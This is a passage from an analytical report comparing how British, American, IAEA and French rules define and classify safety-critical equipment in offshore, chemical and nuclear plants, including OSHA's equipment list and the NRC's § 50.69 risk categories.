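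There are two plausible explanations. Operators may have classified too few components as safety-critical, since a power supply that a fire pump can't run without arguably meets the first test already. Or they may have classified components correctly and then treated "not safety-critical" as permission to neglect maintenance. The published summaries don't show which was more common. In the first case, verifiers should have challenged the record. In the second, some minimum standard of maintenance had to apply to components outside the class too, which is roughly what the NRC staff had wanted from General Design Criterion 1.

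In July 2008, at a parliamentary debate marking 20 years since Piper Alpha, the minister responsible for HSE asked it to review the industry's progress, according to HSE's *Key programme final reports*. The review, published in 2009, found good progress on the condition of plant and said the industry needed to do more to maintain it, SHP reported. Operators had just spent two years under threat of prosecution, so the improvement can't simply be attributed to the definition or the verifiers.

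### The American list

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took a different approach to chemical plants. Its Process Safety Management standard of 1992 applies to processes that contain more than a threshold quantity of any of 137 listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. Employers must keep certain equipment in these processes in sound mechanical condition, with written maintenance procedures, trained staff, regular inspections and tests, and records of the results. The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, and paragraph (j)(1) names the equipment:

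- pumps
- storage tanks and pressure vessels
- pipework and its valves
- equipment that relieves or vents excess pressure
- systems for shutting the process down in an emergency
- controls, which include sensors, alarms, interlocks and other monitoring devices

OSHA had considered basing the rule on criticality instead. In the preamble to the 1992 rule, which Louisiana Law Blog quotes, the agency observed that equipment critical to one employer's process might not be critical to another's, so such a rule could leave people confused about what it covered. OSHA decided that some equipment was critical in all processes and listed that equipment.

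A list like this is easy to apply because an inspector who finds a pump in a covered process doesn't have to ask what would happen if it failed. It can also include components that a functional test misses. In a covered chemical process, a valve indicator like the one at Three Mile Island would be on the list as a monitoring device, even if the plant's engineers had never considered that it might mislead an operator.

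The list still leaves some doubt about what is covered. It includes pumps but not compressors, and it doesn't mention electrical power, firefighting equipment or the steel that holds up the pipes. OSHA tried to close the gap in the 1992 preamble by writing that an employer who considers other equipment critical "should consider that equipment to be covered". But this is in the preamble, not the rule, and as Louisiana Law Blog points out, "should" is permissive.

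Lists also go out of date, and OSHA's list of chemicals suggests how hard they are to revise. In 1995, an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers. OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Prevention of Major Chemical Accidents* (2013) gives the likely cause as a reaction between water, aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite. The two solids rate only 1 and 2 on the standard instability scale, which runs from 0 to 4. They become extremely hazardous when both are mixed with water, but a list of individual substances is badly suited to recording that. OSHA put a rulemaking on reactive chemicals on its agenda in 2000 and took it off in 2002 without publishing anything. Labour unions petitioned again in 2003, and in 2013 OSHA was still asking the public what to do about reactive chemicals.

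### Bare steel at Point Comfort

On October 6, 2005, a trailer towed by a forklift through a Formosa Plastics plant in Point Comfort, Texas, snagged a small drain valve and pulled it out of a system containing liquid propylene. The propylene vaporised and exploded. The accident injured sixteen people and shut the unit for five months.

The CSB's main finding about equipment was that the steel structure supporting the pressure relief valves and emergency vent piping had no fireproofing. It concluded that fireproofing would probably have made the consequences less severe, and that Formosa and the company that sold it the plant design had failed to evaluate updates to good engineering practice.

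This shows a gap in the list, which includes relief valves and vents but not the steel they need to stay upright in a fire. The steel would probably have qualified under the British definition, because it is part of the installation and its collapse could contribute substantially to a major accident.

Classifying the steel might not have protected it. Paragraph (j) is largely about maintenance, and a beam can pass every inspection for rust and still lack fireproofing. Someone would have had to ask how long the beam needed to survive in a fire. A British-style performance standard would include that question, but adding "structural steel" to OSHA's list might not have prompted it. The CSB cited the accident when arguing that employers should have to keep up with new engineering practice, but not when arguing about the list.

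The list also did not protect the valve that the trailer tore out, although it includes valves in covered piping. The hazard was traffic, which no valve maintenance programme would address. The accident is good evidence that an unlisted component can affect a listed one, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens or whether a different definition would have reduced the damage.

### The attempt to extend the list

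On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killing at least 15 people, most of them firefighters. The process safety standard did not cover the site. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules that August, and in December OSHA published a request for information listing 17 possible changes. The ninth would extend paragraph (j) to all equipment the employer identifies as critical to process safety.

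OSHA could already cite employers for neglecting unlisted equipment. Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the general duty clause, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure people. OSHA explained that it used this clause because the list was limited, and that changing the rule would give industry "proper notice". American utilities had made a similar point about the term "important to safety" in 1984.

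OSHA had also tried to widen the rule by interpretation. In a 2008 letter, which Louisiana Law Blog quotes, it said that utility systems had to meet process safety requirements if they could cause a release of a hazardous chemical or interfere with the response to one. This reads like quite a good functional definition, but it came in a letter about a rule whose text contains a list. OSHA had lost a similar argument in 1997, when an administrative law judge ruled in *Meer* against its reading of the rule's exemption for certain storage tanks. The CSB quoted *Meer* in its 2014 comments on organisational changes, warning that courts might not uphold citations based on interpretation alone. An employer could make the same objection to a citation based on the 2008 letter.

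The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose parallel rules have the same equipment list, asked similar questions in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2014). Its examples of unlisted equipment that could reasonably count as critical were software that interacts with process components, as well as electrical power and other utilities that interact with pumps, valves or control systems.

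American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, the refiners' trade association, opposed an open-ended category of safety-critical equipment. It told the EPA that its members had no general consensus on what the term meant, and that without a clear definition inspectors would misuse it after accidents to justify citations. The association said that if the agency knew of hazardous equipment the rule left out, it should name that equipment and take public comment on adding it.

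The worry about hindsight is reasonable, because whatever failed looks critical after an explosion. In the British system, the operator has a record from before the accident with a verifier's comments on it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the definition also covers items the operator didn't record. An operator on trial for breaching the verification rules can defend itself by proving that someone other than its own employees was at fault and that it took all reasonable precautions. That defence might help a company whose verifier gave it bad advice, but not one whose own engineers overlooked a pump.

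The claim that nobody knows what "safety-critical" means is weaker, because British operators had been applying a statutory definition since 1996. The American Petroleum Institute had also defined the term, in a recommended practice for designing offshore facilities. According to IADC Lexicon's *Safety Critical Element*, the Institute's definition covers any component of a structure, equipment, plant or system "whose failure could cause a major accident". Refiners might fairly answer that this is looser than the British definition because it lacks the word "substantially", and that a definition written for designers is a poor basis for a fine.

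OSHA's idea would have limited the use of hindsight by applying the new duty only to equipment that "the employer identifies" as critical. An employer who identified nothing would therefore have had no new duties. A careful company that listed its backup generator as critical and then missed a test could have been cited, while a careless company that never thought about its generator could not, at least under paragraph (j). Britain avoids this by defining the class of critical equipment independently of the operator's opinion and having an outsider comment on the operator's record.

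The CSB wanted the US to adopt most of the British model. In its comments of March 2014, it told OSHA to drop the "list-based approach" and have companies identify their own safety-critical elements and demonstrate to the regulator that each had a performance standard and a verification scheme. Louisiana Law Blog objected that the CSB had given no method for identifying the elements and had not explained how its performance standards would differ from the good engineering practice that employers already had to follow. The first objection seems right, though the CSB had suggested that the regulator could publish common examples or criteria. The second seems weaker, because industry codes describe how to build or inspect a kind of equipment, while a performance standard describes what a particular component, such as a valve, has to do in a particular plant's worst accident.

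As a compromise, the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M proposed that OSHA keep the list and add any equipment identified as a potential cause of a catastrophic release in the employer's process hazard analysis, a review of what could go wrong that the rule already requires. This wording would miss some unlisted equipment that only limits the harm after a release, such as a water spray system, which the second British test covers. But adding a functional test to a list has a clear advantage over using a functional test alone, because listed equipment stays covered even if the analysis misses a hazard. In August 2012, a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, failed because of a common form of corrosion, leading to a fire. The CSB found that Chevron's hazard analysis had not identified corrosion as a possible cause of a leak or rupture in that piping. If only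 equipment flagged by the analysis had counted, the pipe might have fallen outside the rule. It was covered because piping was on the list, though this did not prevent the fire.

A system like the CSB's would also need people to run it. In the same comments, the CSB warned that third-party auditors hired by industry might not be objective without rules on their independence, and that they could not replace a competent, well-staffed regulator. The same caution applies to verifiers. In Britain, the regulator must accept a safety case before a platform can operate, whereas OSHA has no comparable step at which it would see a chemical plant's list of elements.

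The rulemaking has moved slowly since then. According to the official timetable in SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*, OSHA began consulting small businesses in June 2015, completed the resulting report in August 2016, and held its next public meeting in October 2022. The CSB (2022) sent further comments that November. As of August 2024, the next scheduled step was to analyse comments.

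In September 2025 OSHA moved the rule to its list of long-term actions (J. J. Keller, *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda*, 2025), and it was still there in the agenda of July 3, 2026. According to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), OSHA doesn't expect to take new regulatory action on such items within 12 months. The EPA is preparing to amend its chemical accident rules, partly to bring them back into line with OSHA's. The equipment list in paragraph (j) is still the one OSHA wrote in 1992.

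## Classifying nuclear equipment by measured risk, 1991 to 2004 and after

The NRC's three criteria for "safety-related" equipment predate OSHA's list. In the 1990s, the agency began letting operators also apply a second test, based on how much each item contributes to the risk of an accident.

A second test was needed because the safety-related class depends on design-basis events. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), the industry trade association's guidance usually called NEI 00-04, regulators had adopted this approach more than 30 years earlier, without data from operating plants. By 2005, US reactors had run for over 2,700 reactor-years, and every US plant had a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that drew on this experience. These assessments showed that some safety-related equipment contributed very little to risk, while some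 equipment outside the class contributed a lot.

The core spray pumps in a boiling-water reactor, which supply cooling water at low pressure after a large pipe breaks, are safety-related but can matter little. Large breaks are rare, and a separate injection system with at least two redundant sets of equipment can do the same job. The main feedwater system can matter more, although it serves none of the three safety-related purposes, because losing it shuts down the reactor and leaves the plant depending on its backup systems. The older classification takes little account of how often each event happens, whereas a PRA starts with those frequencies.

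### A maintenance rule and a one-word error

On July 10, 1991, sixteen days after the Commission's secretary closed the paper on "important to safety", the NRC published a maintenance rule, § 50.65, that covers much more than safety-related equipment. According to the NRC's later summary, the rule also covers equipment that operators rely on in their emergency procedures, and equipment whose failure could disable a safety function, trigger an emergency shutdown or activate a safety-related system. It would probably cover the purification equipment that started the accident at Three Mile Island.

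Operators set performance goals for this equipment and monitor it against them, or show that their preventive maintenance is working. If performance falls short, they must correct it. They must also assess and manage the added risk when they take equipment out of service for maintenance, but they may limit that assessment to items that a risk-informed evaluation has found significant. The NRC had therefore used function to define which equipment outside the safety-related class its maintenance requirements covered, after it had just given up trying to do the same for quality assurance.

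The maintenance rule also contained a mistake, repeated from a 1983 rule on electrical equipment. The drafters of the 1983 rule had taken the three safety-related criteria from the earthquake rule but joined them with "and" instead of "or". Under a literal reading, an item had to serve all three purposes to count as safety-related. The NRC used the same wording in 1996 when it added a general definition to § 50.2.

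The NRC's *Definition of Safety-Related Structures, Systems, and Components* (1997) replaced "and" with "or" in all three places. The agency had found nothing in its records to explain the earlier change in wording. Its guidance on the electrical rule listed typical safety-related equipment, none of which would have met all three criteria. The agency treated the error as grammatical and corrected it without first asking for comments, on the grounds that it and the plants had always understood the criteria as alternatives.

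That seems right, but it means the binding text was wrong for 14 years while people relied on guidance and habit for the correct meaning. The error did little harm because everyone agreed what the text should have said. Nobody could have corrected "important to safety" this way, because the utilities and the NRC staff understood the term differently.

### South Texas and the limits of relaxing one rule

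In August 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. In March 1996 the South Texas Project asked to grade its quality assurance by risk. It would keep the safety-related class but reduce quality assurance for items in the class that ranked low in its risk analysis. The NRC approved the plan in November 1997.

The South Texas plant judged many items to be of low safety significance, but the savings were disappointing. Although the quality assurance rule had been relaxed for these items, replacements still had to meet separate regulations on accident environments, earthquakes and pressure equipment. South Texas therefore applied in 1999 for exemptions from the whole range of special treatment requirements, and received them in 2001.

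The NRC refused one part of South Texas's request, for exemptions from some of the General Design Criteria. It considered these exemptions unnecessary because the criteria govern what equipment must be able to do, while special treatment governs how the operator proves that the equipment can do it. The NRC used the same distinction when it wrote a general rule, which relaxed the requirements for proof but kept the requirements for function.

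### The four boxes of § 50.69

The general rule, § 50.69, took effect in December 2004. It keeps the safety-related class intact and also sorts everything in the plant by whether it performs a "safety significant function". The NRC defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could have a "significant adverse effect on defense-in-depth, safety margin, or risk". Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on one of them. The safety margin is the difference between what equipment can withstand and what it would have to withstand in an accident.

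The two divisions produce four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC categories:

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: keeps all special treatment | RISC-2: keeps its existing requirements and gains some new ones |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3: loses most special treatment but must still work in a design-basis event | RISC-4: loses any special treatment on the rule's list, with nothing in its place |

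Operators gain most from RISC-3. For these items they no longer have to follow:

- the quality assurance criteria in Appendix B
- the prescribed tests of electrical equipment for accident environments
- the prescribed tests and analyses for earthquakes
- many of the testing, inspection and repair provisions of the engineering codes
- the maintenance rule, apart from the duty to manage risk during maintenance work
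- leak tests on certain containment valves and penetrations, such as those no more than one inch across
- the duties to report defects and plant events to the NRC

The operator must still ensure "with reasonable confidence" that a RISC-3 item can do its safety-related job under design-basis conditions, including earthquakes, throughout its service life. The operator must also inspect and test the item periodically and correct any faults. For example, a RISC-3 motor that would face steam in an accident must still be designed to survive it, but the operator doesn't have to prove this with a qualification test. The NRC also kept the code requirements on fracture toughness, a material's resistance to sudden cracking from a small flaw, because an earthquake could break many brittle parts at once.

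RISC-2 covers equipment that the old definition left out. Industry commenters feared that the NRC was extending Appendix B to these items, but the NRC denied this. Instead, an operator needs a technical basis for the performance its risk analysts assume. If they assume that an ordinary pump starts 99 times in 100, the operator must have evidence for that figure and monitor whether the pump meets it. The operator must also report any event that prevented a RISC-2 item from performing its safety-significant function.

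Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, a plant first treats equipment that is "important to safety" but not safety-related as non-safety-related, then classifies it as RISC-2 or RISC-4. The plant can therefore rank this equipment by risk even though nobody has defined the class.

An operator may choose which systems to classify, but it must classify the whole of each system so that it doesn't overlook a function that several components share. A panel makes the final decision, and its members must together have expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. Under the guideline, the panel can always move an item up to the high class, but it cannot move an item down if the item was significant in the main risk model or the check on defence in depth. It has some discretion over items that were significant only in a fire or earthquake model.

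### Two importance measures

Engineers compare items using two ratios, usually calculated from the core damage frequency, the PRA's estimate of how often per year the reactor core would be severely damaged. They repeat the calculation using the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material.

The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the plant's risk that would disappear if the item never failed:

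Fussell-Vesely = 1 − (risk with the item perfect ÷ base risk)

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the item were certain to fail:

Risk achievement worth = risk with the item failed ÷ base risk

Under the guideline, an item is a candidate for the high class if its Fussell-Vesely value is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2.

In an invented example, a plant has a base core damage frequency of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years. If one valve never failed, the frequency would be 9.96 × 10⁻⁶. If that valve were always failed, it would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The valve's Fussell-Vesely value is 1 − 0.996 = 0.004, just below its threshold. Its risk achievement worth is 4, twice the threshold for that measure, so the valve exceeds only the second threshold.

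The measures differ because this valve is very reliable. The three frequencies imply that it fails about once in 750 demands, so its failures add little to the risk today, although the plant depends on it heavily. If engineers used only Fussell-Vesely, they might relax the maintenance that keeps the valve reliable. Risk achievement worth has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't reflect how often the item fails.

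Redundant items need a further test. In the guideline's example, three valves back each other up. Losing valve A alone has a risk achievement worth of only 1.7, because the other two remain. If a common cause stops all three from opening, the worth is 54. The guideline sets a separate threshold of 20 for common-cause failures, and all three valves exceed it.

Both measures are ratios to the plant's base risk, so a change elsewhere in the model can alter an item's class. Suppose analysts at the invented plant add a pessimistic estimate for internal flooding, which raises the base risk by 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ through accidents that do not involve the valve. The base risk is now 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the risk with the valve failed is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. The risk achievement worth falls from 4 to 1.6, which puts the valve below the threshold although the valve itself has not changed. Under the guideline, engineers therefore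 calculate the measures with and without a dominant flooding estimate of this kind. They also assess fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods separately from internal events at full power.

Many low-significance items can also matter together. If an item becomes five times as likely to fail, the plant's risk rises by four times the item's Fussell-Vesely value, or about 2 percent for an item just under the threshold. If a hundred such items deteriorated that much, the risk would at least triple. The guideline's final step is therefore to multiply the failure rates of all the low-significance items at once, by a factor such as 3 to 5, and recalculate the plant's risk.

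The result must stay within the NRC's limits for a "small" increase. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year or less, the increase may be up to 10⁻⁵ a year in total across all the systems the operator ever classifies under the rule. The invented plant could therefore pass even if its calculated risk doubled, but it would fail with the hundred deteriorating items. Its operator could respond by keeping more of those items in the high class, or by choosing a smaller factor if its monitoring would detect a deterioration of that size.

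### Objections to the rule

State governments and public-interest groups raised most of the safety objections when the NRC proposed the rule in 2003. One objection was that the risk models were incomplete. The rule requires a PRA only for accidents that begin with internal events at full power. For fires, earthquakes, storms and shutdown periods, an operator may use simpler screening methods. The critics supported requiring an NRC-reviewed PRA that covered all of these. Industry commenters answered that other parts of the process already dealt with these risks.

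The NRC sided with industry, partly because screening methods classify more equipment as safety-significant. For example, screening would classify a barrier against tornado debris as safety-significant even at a site with few tornadoes, where a PRA might show that the barrier matters little. An operator that wants to relax more requirements therefore has a reason to build a better PRA.

This is a good answer for hazards that somebody has thought to analyse. The guideline's sensitivity tests are little help with failures missing from the model, such as an operator misled by an indicator light, because they raise human error rates to the top of their plausible range only for errors the model already contains. The plant's expert panel might notice the omission, since it has to consider operating experience as well as the model.

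Common-cause failure was a more serious objection, because § 50.69 lets an operator relax treatment for many items at once. The NRC acknowledged that RISC-3 items could be significant collectively even though each was insignificant alone. Besides the threshold of 20 and the combined recalculation, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline has engineers assume that an item and all its identical low-ranked backups in the same system have failed, then confirm that other equipment could still prevent core damage. At the Institute's suggestion, the NRC also required operators to find the cause of significant faults in RISC-3 items and prevent them from recurring.

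These measures work best within a single system. PRA analysts don't normally model common causes that cross systems, and the guideline's justification is that systems differ in design and working conditions. But if an operator starts buying cheaper relays from one supplier for a dozen systems, those differences shrink. Raising every failure rate by a factor of 3 captures some of the resulting risk, but still treats relays in separate systems as failing independently. Plants may also find it harder to learn from each other about a bad batch, because the rule removes the duties to report defects and events involving RISC-3 items. The NRC doubted that these reports would be much use to other plants, because treatment would vary so much between them.

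The third dispute was over how much care RISC-3 items would get. State commenters and public-interest groups wanted the NRC to approve each operator's plans in advance. They also wanted detailed requirements, and some cited the industry's past experience with substandard parts. Industry commenters thought even the general wording in the draft was too prescriptive. Some also read it in ways the NRC had not intended. They suggested that simply exercising a pump or valve would show that it could cope with an accident, and one thought operators could ignore ageing in RISC-3 electrical equipment.

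The NRC rejected both readings. Experience had shown that a valve can open and close normally in a routine test and still fail to do so under accident conditions. Yet the agency responded by removing detail from the rule. It left a general duty to maintain performance, added a requirement that treatment be consistent with the assumptions behind the item's classification, and put its corrections in the preamble. OSHA also tried to extend its equipment list through a preamble, but the NRC was in a stronger position because the rule itself requires RISC-3 items to work under design-basis conditions.

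Nobody had good evidence on how much losing the treatment would affect reliability. Some commenters cited a study suggesting that commercial and safety-related parts fail at similar rates, but the NRC had not reviewed it and declined to rely on it. The agency also accepted that it is hard to predict how a particular change in treatment will affect reliability. The factor of 3 to 5 is therefore an assumption about how much reliability could deteriorate, and later monitoring is supposed to check it.

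Monitoring could take years to detect a drop in reliability. Suppose a plant has 100 valves that each fail once in 750 demands, and tests each valve four times a year. On average, it would see about one failure every two years. If the valves became three times less reliable, it would see roughly three failures every two years, and operators might need several years of records to be confident that the increase was not due to chance. Even then, the tests would reveal only faults that show up under test conditions. The NRC's 2021 inspection procedure has inspectors verify that operators have considered their RISC-3 performance data and made any necessary adjustments. This check is useful, but it depends on the same data.

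### Binding categories, numbers in guidance

Section 50.69 fixes the four categories, the meaning of a safety-significant function, the expertise on the panel and the steps of the process. The importance thresholds are in the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, not in Section 50.69. The guideline also contains the suggested factor of 3 to 5, while the limits on added risk come from NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC accepts the Institute's method, with some exceptions and clarifications, in its *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*.

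Numbers are easier to change in guidance than in a rule. The NRC wrote the one-inch limit on leak-test relief into the rule, and it explained in 2004 that accepting a larger size would probably have meant publishing the proposal again for comment. It added that an operator who could justify a larger size could seek an exemption. By contrast, the NRC planned to revise both the industry guidance and its own guide using lessons from the pilot application.

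The Institute had an interest in where the thresholds fell. It chose 0.005 and 2 because regulators had already accepted those values for similar purposes, not because it had derived them from a safety goal. The NRC separately limits total added risk, which makes lenient thresholds less likely to go unnoticed.

The rule's flexible wording also led the NRC to require a licence amendment from operators that want to use it. The agency decided that terms such as "small" and "sufficient quality" meant its staff would need considerable engineering judgement to review each plant's process. One commenter argued that the requirement would discourage operators from using the rule. Once the NRC has approved a plant's method, the operator can apply it to further systems without asking again, but only if it stays within what the agency reviewed, so a threshold that began as guidance can become a fairly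 firm constraint on that plant.

Adoption started slowly. Southern Nuclear Operating Company submitted the pilot application on August 31, 2012, nearly eight years after the NRC published the rule. The licence amendment may have deterred operators, as may the work of justifying the assumed performance of all the equipment in the risk model. Some commenters had warned that this work would require an enormous programme even if an operator classified only a few systems. The NRC estimated the benefits using prices from South Texas and Surry that date from before any plant had adopted the rule, so the prices indicate what an operator might save on a single part but exclude the cost of classifying the plant.

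## Nuclear rules outside the United States: law, guidance and France's binding definition

The NRC wrote four risk categories into law in § 50.69 and left the numerical thresholds to guidance. Other nuclear authorities combine rules and guidance differently. The IAEA requires classification in one document and recommends a method in another. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces broad duties and describes classes only in guidance for its own inspectors. France puts the definition in a binding order and requires each operator to list the components that meet it.

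### From function to class at the IAEA

The IAEA writes its Safety Requirements with "shall" and its Safety Guides with "should", and a designer may replace a measure in a guide with an equivalent one. Both kinds of document bind the agency's own operations and the national projects it assists. Elsewhere, they become law only if a government adopts them. Requirement 22 of SSR-2/1, the IAEA's design standard for nuclear power plants, requires designers to identify all items important to safety and classify them by function and safety significance. SSG-30, a 2014 guide, recommends a method for doing this, and the IAEA's *Application of the Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components* (2016) explains how to carry out each step.

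Under SSG-30, engineers begin with three main safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the reactor and the stored fuel, and confining radioactive material. They then identify the more specific functions the plant needs in each state, from normal operation to a severe accident. A function includes whatever supports it, so pumping cooling water includes supplying the pump with electricity.

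The engineers next place each function in one of three categories, based on how bad the consequences would be if the function failed when needed, how often the triggering event occurs, and what state the function brings the plant to. In a "controlled state", the main safety functions are working and will last long enough for operators to take the next steps. In a "safe state", the reactor is shut down and will stay stable for a long time.

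Severity is high if the failure could release more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for a design-basis accident. It is medium if the release could exceed the lower limits for "anticipated operational occurrences", meaning faults that designers expect at least once in a plant's life. It is low if workers could receive doses above their authorised limits. (Breaching certain physical limits of the plant can also make the severity high or medium.)

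| What the function does | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the plant to a controlled state after an expected fault or a design-basis accident | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Brings the plant to a safe state and keeps it there | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| Limits the harm from rarer accidents that designers consider separately ("design extension conditions") | Category 2 or 3 | None | None |

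Under the last row, equipment for the worst accidents can face less demanding engineering rules than equipment for milder ones, because the IAEA expects the worst accidents to be much rarer. That is reasonable only if designers have judged the frequencies correctly. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had not provided for the tsunami that flooded backup diesel generators there in March 2011. SSG-30 was published in 2014 but reflects experience only up to 2010, and the IAEA left the lessons of Fukushima to a future revision.

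Functions that give staff the information they need in an accident belong in at least category 3. The relief-valve indicator at Three Mile Island would probably have qualified, since operators needed to know whether the reactor was losing coolant.

Equipment is initially assigned the class that matches its function's category, and an item with several functions gets the highest class among them. Engineers may lower the class if the plant doesn't need the item until some time after an accident starts, but they must show that it will be reliable enough, for example because staff would have time to repair it or use an alternative.

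Engineers classify some items directly by what would happen if they failed, without using the categories. Examples are the shell of a reactor vessel and a concrete wall between two pumps, which protect the plant by staying intact. Equipment that performs no safety function also needs a suitable class if its failure could impair a categorised function, unless the design rules this out. Britain's offshore inspectors found that operators poorly understood this kind of interaction.

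Finally, the engineers check their classes against a probabilistic risk assessment. The IAEA expects the classes and the assessment to agree, and asks for further analysis and a written justification if they don't. Risk analysis therefore serves mainly to check a classification based on functions. In the United States, by contrast, a plant using § 50.69 can drop most special treatment requirements for a safety-related pump if the pump adds little to risk.

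### Two meanings of "safety related"

"Safety-related", the central term in US nuclear rules, has a different meaning at the IAEA. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a safety system as one that shuts down the reactor, removes heat from the core after shutdown, or limits the consequences of expected faults and design-basis accidents. A "safety related item" is an item important to safety that belongs neither to a safety system nor to the special features for design extension conditions. An emergency cooling pump, as part of a safety system, is therefore safety-related in the US but not under the IAEA's definition. An engineer who reads "not safety related" on a drawing needs to know which definition the designer used before deciding how carefully to treat the part.

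*Evaluation of “Safety Related” and “Important to Safety” terminology for safety classification* (Baroni, Borsoi and colleagues, 2022) treats the two usages as near opposites. It matches the American safety-related class to the IAEA's safety systems, and the IAEA's safety related items to American equipment that is not safety-related. A translator can't apply this mapping to every component. It works for the cooling pump but not for the reactor coolant system, which the IAEA gives as an example of a safety related item. The pressure boundary of that system is also safety-related in the US, because keeping it intact is the first of the three American criteria.

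The IAEA has also changed its definition of "safety related". The 2018 version that Baroni and colleagues quote excluded only safety systems, so a pump installed solely for design extension conditions counted as safety related. That changed when the agency added the second exclusion.

Brazil's nuclear regulator drew most of its rules from American ones, but its standards define "safety related item" inconsistently. Most of the standards that use the term define it as an item important to safety that contains no radioactive material. Another standard covers any item whose failure could affect safety, whether or not it contains radioactive material. Baroni and colleagues could not match the Brazilian term to either the IAEA's or the NRC's.

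British usage is close to the IAEA's, but calling an item a "safety system" or a "safety-related system" doesn't determine how much care it needs. In ONR's *Categorisation of Safety Functions and Classification of Structures, Systems and Components* (2019), safety-related systems mostly keep the plant within normal operation, while safety systems respond to faults and accidents. In separate guidance on computer-based systems, ONR warns that either kind may be in class 1, 2 or 3. A control system that prevents a dangerous fault can therefore be in the same class as the system that would respond to it. In the United States, by contrast, "safety-related" is itself the class, and items in it get special treatment.

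### Britain: broad duties and guidance for inspectors

British nuclear operators, like other employers, have a general legal duty to protect their workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. They also need a licence from ONR. According to ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions*, every nuclear site licence contains 36 standard conditions.

Several of these conditions depend on knowing which equipment matters for safety. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case. Condition 27 forbids an operator from running the plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms, devices and circuits are in good working order. Condition 28 requires regular inspection, maintenance and testing of all plant that may affect safety, wording about as open-ended as "important to safety", the term over which American utilities fought the NRC.

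The classes come from ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which help inspectors judge safety cases. In the 2014 edition, ONR puts a function in category A if it plays a principal role in nuclear safety, in category B if it makes a significant contribution, and in category C if it contributes in any other way. Equipment is in class 1 if it is a principal means of performing a category A function, and in class 2 if it contributes significantly to a category A function or is a principal means of performing a category B function. Any other equipment that contributes to a categorised function is in class 3.

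Words such as "principal" and "significant" leave a lot to inspectors' judgment. Most of the principles are not legal requirements, according to a consultation draft of the next edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). As with the NRC's guides, an operator may take another approach if it can justify it. Here, it must assure inspectors that the result is equally safe. Where the approach differs substantially, ONR suggests that inspectors advise the operator to discuss it early.

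ONR is firmer about the order of the work, and expects operators to categorise functions before they classify equipment. It also expects them to describe each function with as little reference to hardware as possible, for example as "remove heat from the spent fuel pond" rather than "run the pond's circulation pump". Otherwise a designer who already has a pump in mind may describe the function to fit that pump.

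ONR sees less value in classifying evacuation and the fire service, which matter after a large release, because the operator often doesn't fully control them. The operator still has to identify these measures and make sure they are available.

ONR can revise its method by reissuing a guide. The 2019 version covered equipment and explicitly excluded human actions. In issue 2.1, ONR defines classification to include operators classifying human actions as well. An American regulator would have to change a federal regulation to add human actions to the definition of "safety-related".

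Operators still have some protection against an inspector who interprets condition 28 too broadly after an accident. ONR expects them to write down their classification method under condition 14, which governs how they produce safety cases, so the two sides can argue about a document that existed before the accident. The offshore record of safety-critical elements is similar, except that the offshore rules also provide a statutory definition against which to test the operator's list.

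### France: a binding definition and the operator's list

France has such a definition in the *Arrêté du 7 février 2012* (Journal officiel (2012)). This ministerial order sets general rules for all "basic nuclear installations", the legal category that includes power reactors. Most of it took effect on July 1, 2013, and some provisions for existing sites followed later. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, the nuclear safety authority at the time, gave its formal opinion on the draft two weeks before the order's date (ASN (2012)).

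The order defines an "element important for protection" as a structure, system, component or piece of software that performs a function the operator needs in order to demonstrate that it has adequately controlled the installation's risks. Anything that checks whether such a function is being performed also counts. Protection covers public health and safety, nature and the environment, so the definition extends beyond radiation accidents.

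A separate definition covers activities, which are important for protection if they form part of the technical or organisational measures supporting the demonstration, or could affect those measures. The maintenance work that went wrong on Piper Alpha would fit this definition, whereas the British offshore definition covers only parts of the installation and its plant.

Under the order, the operator must identify the elements and activities, specify the requirements for each, and keep the list up to date. An operator that leaves out a qualifying valve has therefore breached the order, even if the valve works properly. OSHA's 2013 idea was weaker because it would have covered only the equipment that an employer chose to identify.

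Like the British offshore definition, the French definition still depends on the operator's analysis, so equipment needed only for a scenario that the safety demonstration omits may fall outside it. French authorities review the demonstration, which limits the problem, but they can also overlook a scenario.

Under French rules issued in 2014, adding, changing or removing an element important for protection counted as a material modification of the plant, so the operator had to assess the possible consequences, reduce them as far as possible and justify what remained. Operators therefore had a reason to keep their list of these elements short, which makes it more important that someone else can check the list against a legal definition.

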